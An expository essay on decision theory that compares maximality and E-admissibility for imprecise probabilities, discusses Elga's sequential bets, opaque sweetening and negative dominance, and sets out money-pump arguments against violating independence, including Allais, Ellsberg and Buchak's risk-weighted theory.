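E(X) ≥ E(Y) for every pair (p, u) in the set,

where E(X) is the expected utility of X on that pair. Like John and David with their pizza, the pairs form a committee, and the agent has a preferential gap wherever the members disagree about which option is better.

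The graduate's committee members differ only in their utilities, and the members for the toothpaste case differ only in their probabilities. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes two further cases in which both are imprecise. In the first, any probability function in the set can be paired with any utility function. In the second, only certain pairs are allowed, as when two experts disagree about both the facts and the values. To get such a set of pairs, Nau has to drop completeness from the standard axioms and also strengthen the axiom that makes the value of an outcome independent of the event in which it occurs.

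### Two rules for a split committee

When the committee disagrees, the agent still has to choose. Two rules say what it may choose from a menu.

- Maximality: X is permitted if, for every option Y on the menu, there is a pair (p, u) on which E(X) ≥ E(Y).
- E-admissibility: X is permitted if there is a pair (p, u) on which E(X) ≥ E(Y) for every option Y on the menu.

Both rules require that, for each rival to X, at least one committee member thinks X is at least as good, so that no rival beats X unanimously. Maximality lets this member differ from rival to rival, while E-admissibility requires the same member for all of them. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal. If the committee has only one member, both rules reduce to maximizing expected utility.

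*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality to work by Robert Aumann in the 1960s and calls Peter Walley its champion. Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) sets out axiomatic foundations for both rules, so the choice between them depends on what each permits.

Suppose an agent thinks the chance of some event is between 0.3 and 0.7, and values money in proportion to its amount. It has three options.

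| Option | Pays if the event happens | Pays if it doesn't | Expected payoff at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Option c is better than a if the probability is 0.3, and better than b if it is 0.7. Neither a nor b is better than c at every probability, so c is maximal. But at any probability, either a or b has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, which is more than c's. E-admissibility therefore excludes c, because it is never the best option.

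Suppose the agent faces this menu twice, with both choices depending on the same event. Taking c both times yields 0.8. Taking a and then b yields 1 for certain, because exactly one of them pays. An agent that applies maximality to one choice at a time may take c twice and forgo a sure gain of 0.2. Over ten rounds, it could get 4 instead of 5.

The agent can also beat c in a single round by tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 whatever the chance of the event, which is always higher than c's. Once the coin toss is on the menu, c is no longer maximal either. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows that the two rules agree whenever the menu includes all such mixtures or has only two options. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every probability, because if the option's expected payoff is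 at least as high as each rival's under some probability, it is also at least as high as that of any mixture of those rivals under the same probability.

### The case for the compromise

Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, nevertheless prefers maximality. He finds it odd that E-admissibility permits c when the only alternative is a, and when the only alternative is b, but forbids it when both are available. A diner who may choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should also be allowed to choose steak when all three are on the menu.

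Levi, in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, holds that comparing options two at a time can't always settle what to choose. The example with a, b and c supports him. The reason to prefer c to a is that the event may be unlikely, but if it is unlikely, b is better than c. Similarly, the reason to prefer c to b is that the event may be likely, but then a is better than c. This objection doesn't apply to steak, because the reasons for preferring it to fish needn't be reasons for choosing chicken.

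Bradley also asks why a mixture should count against c when it isn't on the menu. This is a fair question if the agent can't randomize and won't bet on the event again, because a cautious agent could then reasonably prefer c's guaranteed expected payoff of 0.4 to a or b, whose expected payoff might be only 0.3. But most agents that can choose between a and b can also toss a coin to decide between them.

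Seamus Bradley's later paper *Pick the sugar* defends options that are second best on every ranking in the agent's set. Option c is second best at 0.3 and at 0.7, but it is the worst of the three at 0.5. The defence therefore suits an agent torn between two opposed views better than one that also takes the views in between seriously.

Both rules permit some poor bets. Bradley considers an agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a penny for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet pays a penny more if the coin always lands heads or never does, so both rules permit it. But if the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second is worth about a penny.

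Richard Bradley's strong maximality, the basis of Dynamic Strong Maximality, is a third possible rule. It doesn't help here, because Bradley proves that it permits the same options as maximality when preferences are transitive, and preferences that come from a set of probability and utility functions always are. The two rules can permit different options when preferences are not transitive, as in an example about a teacher who knows students' marks only roughly.

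| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping marks in a subject as no difference. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better at one subject. The teacher can't rank Ann against Carol because their marks overlap in both subjects. Maximality lets the teacher give a prize to Ann or Carol. Strong maximality also excludes Carol, because she ranks equally with Bob, who ranks below Ann.

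### Elga's two bets

E-admissibility prevented the agent from taking c twice only because a and b were on the same menu. Suppose the agent instead chooses first between a and c, then between b and c. Both rules permit the same choices when a menu has two options, and here they permit c each time. The agent may therefore take c twice and again end up with 0.8 instead of 1.

Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities uses a case of this kind, in which someone offers an agent two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other.

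- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The agent knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and won't change its beliefs about the weather between them. Accepting both bets earns $5 whether or not it rains. If p is the probability of rain, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. Refusing A is therefore best if p is above 0.6, and refusing B is best if p is below 0.4. If the agent's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, some are above 0.6 and others are below 0.4, so both maximality and E-admissibility let it refuse A and then refuse B. An expected utility maximizer with a single probability would never refuse both, because p can't be both above 0.6 and below 0.4.

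The blog post *Combining Bets* (2008) uses bets with the same payoffs to show that an agent may reasonably turn down either bet alone, but not both as a package. Elga thinks the same holds when the bets come in sequence, and concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities.

The agent pays nobody in this case, but it can forgo a large gain. Suppose its probability of rain ranges from l to u. Both rules permit it to refuse a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at any price of l or more, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, at any price of 1 − u or more. Together the tickets pay exactly $1, so

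largest sure gain the agent may refuse = 1 − l − (1 − u) = u − l.

For Elga's agent this is 70 cents for each pair of $1 tickets, and for an agent whose range runs from 0.49 to 0.51 it is two cents. The width of the range limits the loss, much as the width of the graduate's gap limited what the recruiter could charge.

### Judging whole plans

The agent can avoid the loss by applying either rule to plans instead of single choices. Elga's two offers allow four plans.

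| Plan | Expected gain | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | 0 | Never |
| Accept only A | 15 − 25p | p is at most 0.4 |
| Accept only B | 25p − 10 | p is at least 0.6 |
| Accept both | 5 | p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |

Accepting both A and B is better than refusing both under every probability, so maximality and E-admissibility each rule out refusing both and permit the other three plans. The agent may refuse A, but it must then accept B.

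This also removes most of the difference between the rules in the earlier example. E-admissibility still never permits c, and maximality now permits it at most once, however many times the agent faces the menu of a, b and c, because replacing two choices of c with one of a and one of b would always add 0.2.

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical in a large decision tree. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, study a form of backward induction that works with sets of plans. The agent starts at the last choices, deletes the partial plans that the rule rejects there, then moves back one step with all the remaining ones and applies the rule again. In Elga's case, all four plans survive the second offer, and the agent deletes the plan to refuse both offers when it works back to the first.

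Huntley and Troffaes prove that, for both rules, this method finds the same plans as comparing them all at once, provided that every probability function in the set gives every state a positive probability. Their example is a walker who can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With precise probabilities, the newspaper is worth buying at any price up to 1.2 units of utility. If the walker gives 10% weight to the possibility that those probabilities are completely wrong, maximality requires buying the newspaper below 0.58, forbids buying it above 1.58, and permits either in between, but a walker who buys it must follow the forecast.

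The method works only if the agent then keeps to one of the surviving plans. If it applies the rule afresh at the second offer, it may refuse Bet B. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) calls a rule subtree perfect if its solution to the later part of a problem never depends on the larger problem around it. Maximality and E-admissibility both violate this condition, which is close to decision-tree separability. A surviving plan may exclude a later choice that the rule would permit if applied afresh at that point, but it never includes one that the rule would reject. The agent can therefore keep to its plan without ever acting against a preference.

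### Replies to Elga

Elga anticipates the appeal to plans and rejects it. He considers Sally, who cares only about money and might be offered Bet B either after refusing Bet A or on its own. Her beliefs about rain and the money she stands to win or lose are the same in both cases, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one but not the other. He makes the same objection to the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when no single choice in it is.

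He also considers whether acting might change Sally's beliefs, so that refusing A narrows her range for rain to 60–80% and she then accepts B. But by the same logic, someone who decides to wear a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although their choice of clothing is no evidence about the weather.

Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* replies with a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which the values are imprecise instead of the probabilities. One box contains tickets for a safari and another has tickets for a scuba holiday. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one. You can't rank the holidays, even with $50 added to one of them. If you put the money in the safari box, both rules still let you take the scuba box on Tuesday. You would then have a scuba holiday without the $50, when you could have had the same holiday with it.

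Bradley denies that every maximal option is permissible. Preferences rule out some options. When several remain, the agent must pick among them, and some ways of picking are better than others. Putting the money in the safari box commits you to taking that box, even if you never consciously formed a plan, much as asserting something commits you to its consequences. Bradley accepts Elga's point about Sally's preferences, but not that it limits how she should pick.

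Elga could still ask why Sally should honour a commitment that serves none of her present desires. Bradley answers that she has to pick somehow, and that a policy of honouring such commitments has benefits and doesn't go against any of her preferences. The policy secures her the $5 whether or not refusing B would be irrational. In this way it resembles the graduate's habit of never taking something worse than what they gave up.

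Other replies question whether imprecision is the problem. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case against imprecise models. *Choosing from a point of view*, a 2025 Oxford lecture handout, describes two bets that cost £1 each. One pays £3 if an event happens and the other pays £3 if it doesn't, so taking both guarantees a profit of £1. Some theories of risk require certain agents with precise probabilities to decline both bets. Precise probabilities therefore guarantee the profit only when combined with a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

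Some rules for imprecise probabilities also pass Elga's test. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes this for agents who choose the option with the best worst-case expected payoff, a point Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made. Such an agent foresees that it will accept B if it accepts A, gaining a sure $5, and refuse B if it refuses A, gaining nothing, so it accepts A. But the same rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid useful information, and Huntley and Troffaes note that backward induction can lead the agent to a plan that is inferior by the rule's own standard.

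### Which rule costs less

Maximality permits every series of choices that E-admissibility permits. An agent that chooses by E-admissibility therefore never risks forgoing a larger sure gain than it would under maximality, and it sometimes risks less. In the menu of a, b and c, maximality permits c as long as the sure payment is at least 0.3. At 0.3, an agent that took c twice would forgo a sure gain of 0.4, the full width of its range, while an agent that chose by E-admissibility would forgo no sure gain.

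The advantage disappears when each menu has only two options, as in Elga's case, or when the agent can randomize. How the agent picks among the permitted options matters more than which of the two rules it uses. *Choosing How to Choose* finds that the popular rules for imprecise probabilities often require an agent to coordinate its picks across different possible decisions, as an expected utility maximizer would, and often forbid it to pick at random. For example, if Sally tossed a coin over each bet separately, she would refuse both a quarter of the time.

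Maximality has the practical advantage of needing only the agent's preferences between pairs of options, while E-admissibility requires knowing the set of probabilities and utilities behind those preferences. When that set is known and several bets depend on the same event, E-admissibility is safer for an agent that chooses one step at a time. An agent that judges whole plans and keeps to them can use either rule without forgoing a sure gain. It may prefer maximality if it wants to keep a compromise like c available for a choice it will face only once.

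## Can incomplete preferences lead to a worse choice without any exploiter?

Preferential gaps can also cause problems when an agent makes a single choice between two gambles and nobody is trying to exploit it. The arguments for this start from two dominance principles that are compatible with almost any attitude to risk.

- Statewise dominance, the principle behind the coffee drinker's wheel: prefer X to Y if X is at least as good in every state and better in some.
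- Stochastic dominance: prefer X to Y if, for every result r, X gives at least as high a chance as Y of something at least as good as r, and for some r it gives a higher chance.

Suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Neither is statewise dominant, because each pays more on one side of the coin. But the first is stochastically dominant, because equal chances of $4 and $2 are better than equal chances of $3 and $1.

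### A dollar in the left box

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a case in which comparing chances and comparing states lead to different verdicts. You can't rank the safari and the scuba holiday from Hedden's puzzle, even with a little money added to one of them. A fair coin toss determines which tickets go in which of two boxes, and the left box also gets $1, but you can't see inside either box.

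| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | safari + $1 | scuba + $1 |
| Right box | scuba | safari |

Each box gives you an even chance of each holiday, and the left one adds a dollar, so stochastic dominance requires you to prefer the left box. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between a safari with $1 and a scuba holiday, and if it landed tails, it is between a scuba holiday with $1 and a safari. You have no preference in either case. A principle that Hare calls recognition therefore permits you to take the right box, because it allows either option when you have no preference between their results in every state.

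If you do, you never end up with something you like less than what was in the other box. The loss becomes certain only with a second pair of boxes, filled the opposite way on the same toss. Taking the right box both times then gets you both holidays, while taking the left gets you the same holidays plus $2. Recognition, applied to one choice at a time, allows you to miss out on the $2. With $50 in each left box, you could miss out on $100. As with Elga's two bets, you can avoid this by comparing whole plans.

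Preferring the left box carries a smaller risk. You might pay 50 cents to swap the right box for the left, learn how the coin landed, and then swap back, since you would no longer have a preference between them. The graduate's habit of never taking something worse than what they gave up would prevent this.

### Should you choose as if you knew the result?

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that if incomplete preferences are rational at all, you must prefer the left box. They first answer two arguments for the opposite view.

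One argument is that you may defer to a version of yourself who has looked inside both boxes and would have no preference. But you should not always share that version's preferences. Suppose one box holds a safari, plus $1 if the coin landed heads, and the other holds a safari, plus $1 if it landed tails. The informed version of you would prefer the box with the extra $1, but you should be indifferent. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a correct bet wins $10 while a wrong one loses $15. The informed version of you would prefer the correct bet to not betting, but you should not bet.

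The other argument, from Miriam Schoenfield, is that taking the left box can't get you a result you prefer to the one in the right box, so a rule that requires it seems to go beyond anything you care about. Francis and Gustafsson reply that you care about the features that make results attractive, as well as your overall ranking. In their example, the prizes are a career in law, which pays better, and one in poetry, which is more fulfilling. Both gambles offer the same chances of fulfilment, but one pays a dollar more on average. That is a reason to prefer it, and no reason favours the other gamble overall.

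They add that your preferences could form a cycle if you compared gambles only in the states where you prefer one outcome to the other. Suppose these three gambles depend on where a wheel with three equal areas stops.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | safari + $1 | scuba | safari |
| G2 | safari | safari + $1 | scuba |
| G3 | scuba | safari | safari + $1 |

G1 beats G2 on red, G2 beats G3 on blue, and G3 beats G1 on green, with no preference in any other case. You would therefore prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. Recognition only permits choices and doesn't create this cycle, so the example undermines one way of defending Recognition but doesn't refute it.

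### Swapping the sides of the coin

Francis and Gustafsson's own argument for the left box is about whether it matters which side of the coin brings which prize. Call someone coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if they don't care which of two equally likely states gives which prize. The argument has three premises:

1. Preferences are transitive.
2. When comparing two gambles, you can ignore any states in which they give the same result (the sure-thing principle).
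3. You are coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect you care about.

Suppose a week of food poisoning at home is worse than either holiday in every respect. By premise 3, you are coin-flip indifferent between that week and each holiday. We can now compare four gambles on the same wheel.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safari | scuba | home |
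| 2 | home | scuba | safari |
| 3 | scuba | home | safari |
| 4 | scuba | safari | home |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping the week at home with a holiday. You are therefore indifferent between neighbouring gambles, and by transitivity between gambles 1 and 4. These two give the same outcome on green, so you can ignore green, which leaves only a swap of the two holidays between red and blue. You must therefore be coin-flip indifferent between the holidays too, so reversing the contents of the right box makes it neither better nor worse. The left box is the reversed box plus a dollar whichever way the coin lands, so you must prefer the left box to the right one.

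The sure-thing principle is closely related to independence, so someone who already rejects independence can reject this argument. But rejecting independence isn't enough to defend recognition, because many theories that drop independence keep stochastic dominance. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for using stochastic dominance when some outcomes aren't comparable. However, Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents several plausible constraints that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy together.

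### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

A weaker principle, negative dominance, is compatible with taking the left box:

If you prefer gamble X to gamble Y, you prefer some possible result of X to some possible result of Y.

You prefer a safari plus $1 to a safari alone, even though the two outcomes occur on different sides of the coin. Every plausible theory for complete preferences satisfies negative dominance, but when preferences are incomplete, negative dominance conflicts with independence.

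*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman, 2023) gives the example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four of one while losing two of the other. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which she gains and which she loses. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has, so by negative dominance she must not prefer playing the game to keeping what she has. Yet on average the game gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would happily accept if offered outright.

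Lederman derives a preference for the game from independence. He assumes that Mira is risk-neutral and values each extra marble as much as the last marble, and each extra matchstick as much as the last matchstick. The table lists changes to her collection as (matchsticks, marbles), and the changes in each row are equally likely.

| Gamble | Possible changes | Compared with keeping what she has |
|---|---|---|
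| Only matchsticks | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | indifferent |
| Only marbles | (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent |
| Die roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent, by independence |
| Improved die roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | preferred, because two results are better |
| Hard Game | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | preferred, because it is as good as the improved die roll |

For the last step, an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) brings four marbles and loses two matchsticks on average, so Mira is indifferent between it and (−2, 4) for certain. Similarly, she is indifferent between (4, −2) for certain and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4). By independence, she can replace each even chance with its certain equivalent, which gives the Hard Game.

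*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions, which allow Mira to dislike risk or to value each extra item less than the last. Complete preferences can satisfy all the principles at once, which is the argument against incomplete ones.

### Is negative dominance worth keeping?

Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance because of an example about pay and holiday. Someone with a new job can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss that gives either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, both less than the fixed package offers. It seems reasonable to prefer the fixed package to the coin toss without preferring it to either package the toss might give.

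The same answer follows from the committee model of incomplete preferences. Suppose each member values a matchstick at a and a marble at b, both above zero. The Hard Game is then worth a + b on average, so every member favours it, although each of its results has some members against it. Lederman finds it odd that Mira should have to choose the game when she may turn down either of its results. This requirement is less odd under E-admissibility, which forbids keeping the present collection when both trades are available, since every member likes at least one trade.

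Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps negative dominance and stochastic dominance but drops independence. Under this theory, an agent must value a gamble at its average only if she can rank all its possible results. Mira must then value a coin toss between gaining four of each item and losing two of each at its average, but she need not do so for the Hard Game. Lederman doesn't find this theory convincing either, because it doesn't explain why independence should fail for a risk-neutral agent.

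If Mira accepts the Hard Game, she never ends up with something she likes less than what she had. But she can miss out on gains by refusing. If she could play two Hard Games on the same toss, with heads and tails reversed in one of them, she would gain two marbles and two matchsticks for certain. Negative dominance, applied to each game separately, allows her to refuse both. If she could instead play 100 independent games, and had enough of both items to cover any early losses, she would have a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with more of each. Negative dominance doesn't stop her from accepting either set of games as a whole.

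Recognition allows larger losses. Deferentialism, a theory Hare describes but rejects, satisfies recognition. Under it, Mira may turn down a coin toss in which she would either win 100 matchsticks or lose one, because she may judge the win by a utility function that gives matchsticks little weight and the loss by one that gives them great weight. She would be turning down an average gain of 49.5 matchsticks, with no marbles at stake.

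### The same conflict between two people

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) apply negative dominance to judgements about what is better overall. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better for a person, and that an extra $1,000 in salary doesn't change this. A coin toss decides the careers of Patricia and a friend.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia artist, friend banker | Patricia banker, friend artist |
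| Lottery 2 | Patricia artist with $1,000 more, friend artist | both bankers |

Lottery 2 gives Patricia better chances than lottery 1 does and leaves her friend's chances the same, so it seems better overall. But if the two lives aren't comparable, no result of lottery 2 is better than any result of lottery 1. Negative dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better. Unlike the argument about Mira, this one doesn't rely on independence.

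One could deny that a lottery is better overall whenever it gives each person better chances. Some egalitarians already do, because they would rather guarantee two people equal lives than give each a slightly better chance in a lottery that leaves one of them worse off than the other. One could also weaken negative dominance to require only that, however the ranking is completed, some result of the better lottery is better than some result of the other. Lottery 2 satisfies this weaker principle. If being an artist is at least as good as being a banker, its heads result is better than both results of lottery 1, and if being a banker is better, its tails result is. The Hard Game satisfies the principle for the same reason.

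Tarsney and his co-authors draw different conclusions from their proof. Spears takes it as an argument against incompleteness, Lederman rejects negative dominance, and Tarsney rejects the step from individual chances to overall value. The proof shows a conflict between attractive principles, and a theorist's choice of which one to give up doesn't make anyone in the example worse off.

In his paper on Mira, Lederman considers such puzzles only weak evidence that preferences must be complete. Comparisons between gambles may be less orderly than comparisons between outcomes. For example, we can easily say which of two stacks of dollar bills is worth more, even if there isn't always an answer for two casino gambles.

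### The complete class theorem

In a simple version of the complete class theorem, every undominated option maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. An option is undominated if no other option or random mixture of options does at least as well in every state and better in some. This version assumes that there are finitely many states and options, that each option has a known utility in each state, and that the agent can choose between options at random. The statistician Abraham Wald proved results of this kind in the 1940s.

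With two states, one can plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in those states. Random mixtures of the options fill in the shape between the points, and the undominated options lie on its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the ratio of the two states' probabilities.

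The drawing requires a single utility for each result in each state. An agent can assign these utilities only if it already has a complete and transitive ranking of the results, so the theorem can't show that the agent ought to have one. If you can't rank the safari against the scuba holiday, you can't give Hare's boxes fixed positions in the drawing.

Even with complete preferences, the theorem doesn't rule out choosing the right box. Suppose you value a safari $100 more than a scuba holiday, and you value money in proportion to its amount. The right box is undominated because it is better on tails, and it maximizes expected utility if the chance of tails is at least 50.5%. The theorem guarantees only that some such probability exists. It doesn't require you to use the actual chance of 50%, at which the left box is worth $1 more on average.

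## What does an agent lose by violating independence?

Mira can consistently refuse the Hard Game if she gives up the independence axiom. But an agent that violates independence can be led to pay for something it could have kept for free, even if its preferences are complete and transitive.

Consider again someone who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose this person holds a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The draw has two stages. First a wheel spins, and the ticket has a two-in-three chance of surviving. If it does, a coin toss decides between $3 million and nothing. The ticket holder knows that a promoter will make these offers:

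| Offer | If the holder accepts | If the holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the wheel spins, pay $5,000 and hear no more offers | The ticket minus $5,000 | The wheel spins |
| 2. If the ticket survives, swap it for $1 million | $1 million | The coin toss for $3 million |

The holder would take the $1 million at offer 2 because they prefer it to the coin toss. Refusing offer 1 therefore gives them a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than their original ticket. If they like it less even than the ticket minus $5,000, they pay. However the wheel and the coin land, they end up $5,000 worse off than if they had refused both offers.

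Gustafsson calls this the Independence Money Pump. It uses the same premises as the argument against preference cycles, so it doesn't depend on the disputed argument for completeness.

### What limits the fee

The promoter can charge only as much as the holder would pay to have a one-in-three chance of $3 million rather than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If that amount is $20,000, the fee must be lower, however much the holder prefers $1 million to the coin toss.

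She can raise the limit by charging for the later swap too. Suppose the holder would pay up to $100,000 to have $1 million instead of the coin toss, and she charges $90,000 for the swap. Refusing offer 1 then leads to a two-in-three chance of $910,000. The holder will pay more to avoid this than to avoid a two-in-three chance of the full $1 million.

A holder without foresight can also lose money when the trades come in a different order. They start with a two-in-three chance of $1 million that depends on the same wheel, and pay to swap it for the ticket. If the ticket survives, they pay again to swap it for $1 million, which they would have won without either swap. If the ticket doesn't survive, they have paid once and have nothing, and they would also have won nothing without the swap.

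The dean could offer the professor the same three contracts repeatedly, but the promoter needs a new ticket for each fee, because the wheel spins only once. If the holder gets a ticket every year and keeps the same preferences, the promoter can collect every year. However, a holder who expects many tickets may stop having those preferences. Someone who prefers $1 million to one even chance of $3 million may well prefer a hundred separate chances of that kind to $100 million. The hundred chances bring in $150 million on average, and the probability that they bring in less than $100 million is below one in a thousand.

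### The choices that Allais and Ellsberg described

In Allais's own example, one can picture a draw from 100 balls.

| Lottery | 1 ball | 10 balls | 89 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Yet the two lotteries in each pair pay the same amount if one of the 89 balls is drawn, and for the other 11 balls both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million for sure and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million.

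Someone who prefers the $1 million in that smaller choice violates independence by preferring L4 to L3. Someone who prefers the chance of $5 million violates it by preferring L1 to L2. The promoter can use her scheme on either. But someone with no strict preference in the smaller choice violates only a stronger form of the axiom.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for a correct bet on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They prefer bets with known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above one third.

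### A pump for both patterns

Gustafsson adapts an argument by Howard Raiffa to show how these choosers can be exploited whatever they think of the smaller choice. Suppose an Allais chooser has a ticket that turns into L3 if a coin lands heads and into L2 if it lands tails. The promoter offers to go away for $100. If the chooser refuses, the promoter tosses the coin and then offers a swap for $200, from L3 to L4 after heads or from L2 to L1 after tails. The chooser would accept either swap. The table compares the chances of each prize, before any charges.

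| | $0 | $1M | $5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket (L3 or L2) | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| After the swap (L4 or L1) | 45% | 50% | 5% |

The chances are the same either way, and refusing costs $200, so the chooser pays the $100. They could have kept the original ticket for free by turning down every offer.

The Ellsberg version also starts with a coin toss. The chooser has the bet on "red or yellow" if the coin lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. Exactly one of these bets wins whatever colour is drawn, so the ticket gives an even chance of $100. The swaps change the bets to "black or yellow" on heads and red on tails. Exactly one of these wins too, so the chance is still even. Because of the coin, the unknown mix of colours in the urn doesn't affect the chance of winning, and the chooser pays $1 to avoid paying $2.

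Both versions assume that a higher charge on every prize makes a gamble worse if the chances stay the same, which is a special case of stochastic dominance. Gustafsson argues that cautious people can accept this assumption, because the gamble with the higher charge is no safer in any respect. Lara Buchak, the best-known defender of the Allais preferences, accepts stochastic dominance in full.

The later charge has to be small enough for the chooser to accept both swaps, and the first fee has to be even smaller. If the chooser would pay $10,000 to have L1 rather than L2 but only $500 to have L4 rather than L3, the promoter gets less than $500.

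### The version that expected utility theory needs

The promoter's first scheme works only if mixing in a third option reverses the agent's preference. Independence also forbids mixtures that turn a preference into indifference or a preferential gap. Gustafsson proves that the other three axioms don't imply expected utility theory when combined with a weaker version of independence that bans only reversals, or one that bans only the Allais and Ellsberg patterns.

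The table shows what his arguments add to the premises of the first scheme. ApC means A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Preferences | Further premises |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B, but BpC ≻ ApC | None |
| Allais and Ellsberg preferences | Dominance for equally likely prizes |
| A ≻ B, but ApC ∼ BpC | A stronger dominance principle and transitivity |
| A ≻ B, but ApC ∥ BpC | Completeness |
| A ∼ B, but ApC ≻ BpC | As for the third row, and that any souring makes an option worse |

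The standard axiom rules out the first, third and fourth rows. The last row matters only for a stronger form, under which X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ.

In the third row, suppose the ticket holder is indifferent between a one-in-three chance of $3 million and a two-in-three chance of $1 million, but would still pay up to $60,000 to have $1 million rather than the coin toss. They would therefore accept the later swap at the promoter's price of $50,000, so refusing offer 1 leads to a two-in-three chance of $950,000. By dominance, this is worse than a two-in-three chance of $1 million and so, by transitivity, than the original ticket. The holder will again pay to avoid the later offer, up to about $33,000 if they weigh the $50,000 charge by its two-in-three chance.

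No comparable scheme works in the fourth row, because the holder has no preference between the original ticket and what refusing leads to, and so has no reason to pay. Gustafsson rules out these preferences only through his separate argument for completeness, which depends on the precaution principle. A critic of that principle can therefore also resist the full independence axiom, while accepting that reversals are costly.

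### Giving more weight to the worse results

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows the Allais preferences. The agent starts from the utility of a gamble's worst result, then adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If the results from worst to best are o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, then

value = u(o₁) + r(P(o₂ or better)) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(P(oₙ)) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

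*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that this is ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p. An agent with r(p) = p² is cautious, because it gives a weight of only 25% to an improvement that has a 50% chance of happening. An agent with r(p) = √p seeks risk.

Suppose r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 1.4. The Allais lotteries then have these values:

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
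|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.4 | 0.984 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.10² × 1.4 | 0.0140 |

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Buchak notes in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) that these preferences also appear if u($5M) is 2, but considers that figure too high for most people.

This agent is vulnerable to the promoter's first scheme. It values a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million at (10/11)² × 1.4, or about 1.16, which is more than it values $1 million. Suppose it has $1 million and knows that the promoter will draw one of the 100 balls. If one of the 11 comes up, she will offer to swap the $1 million for the chance of $5 million, and the agent will accept. Before the draw, the agent therefore in effect holds L2. It prefers L1, which it would have without the offer, so it pays her not to make the offer. If each extra dollar adds no more utility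 than the one before, the agent will pay any fee below $15,900, and perhaps more.

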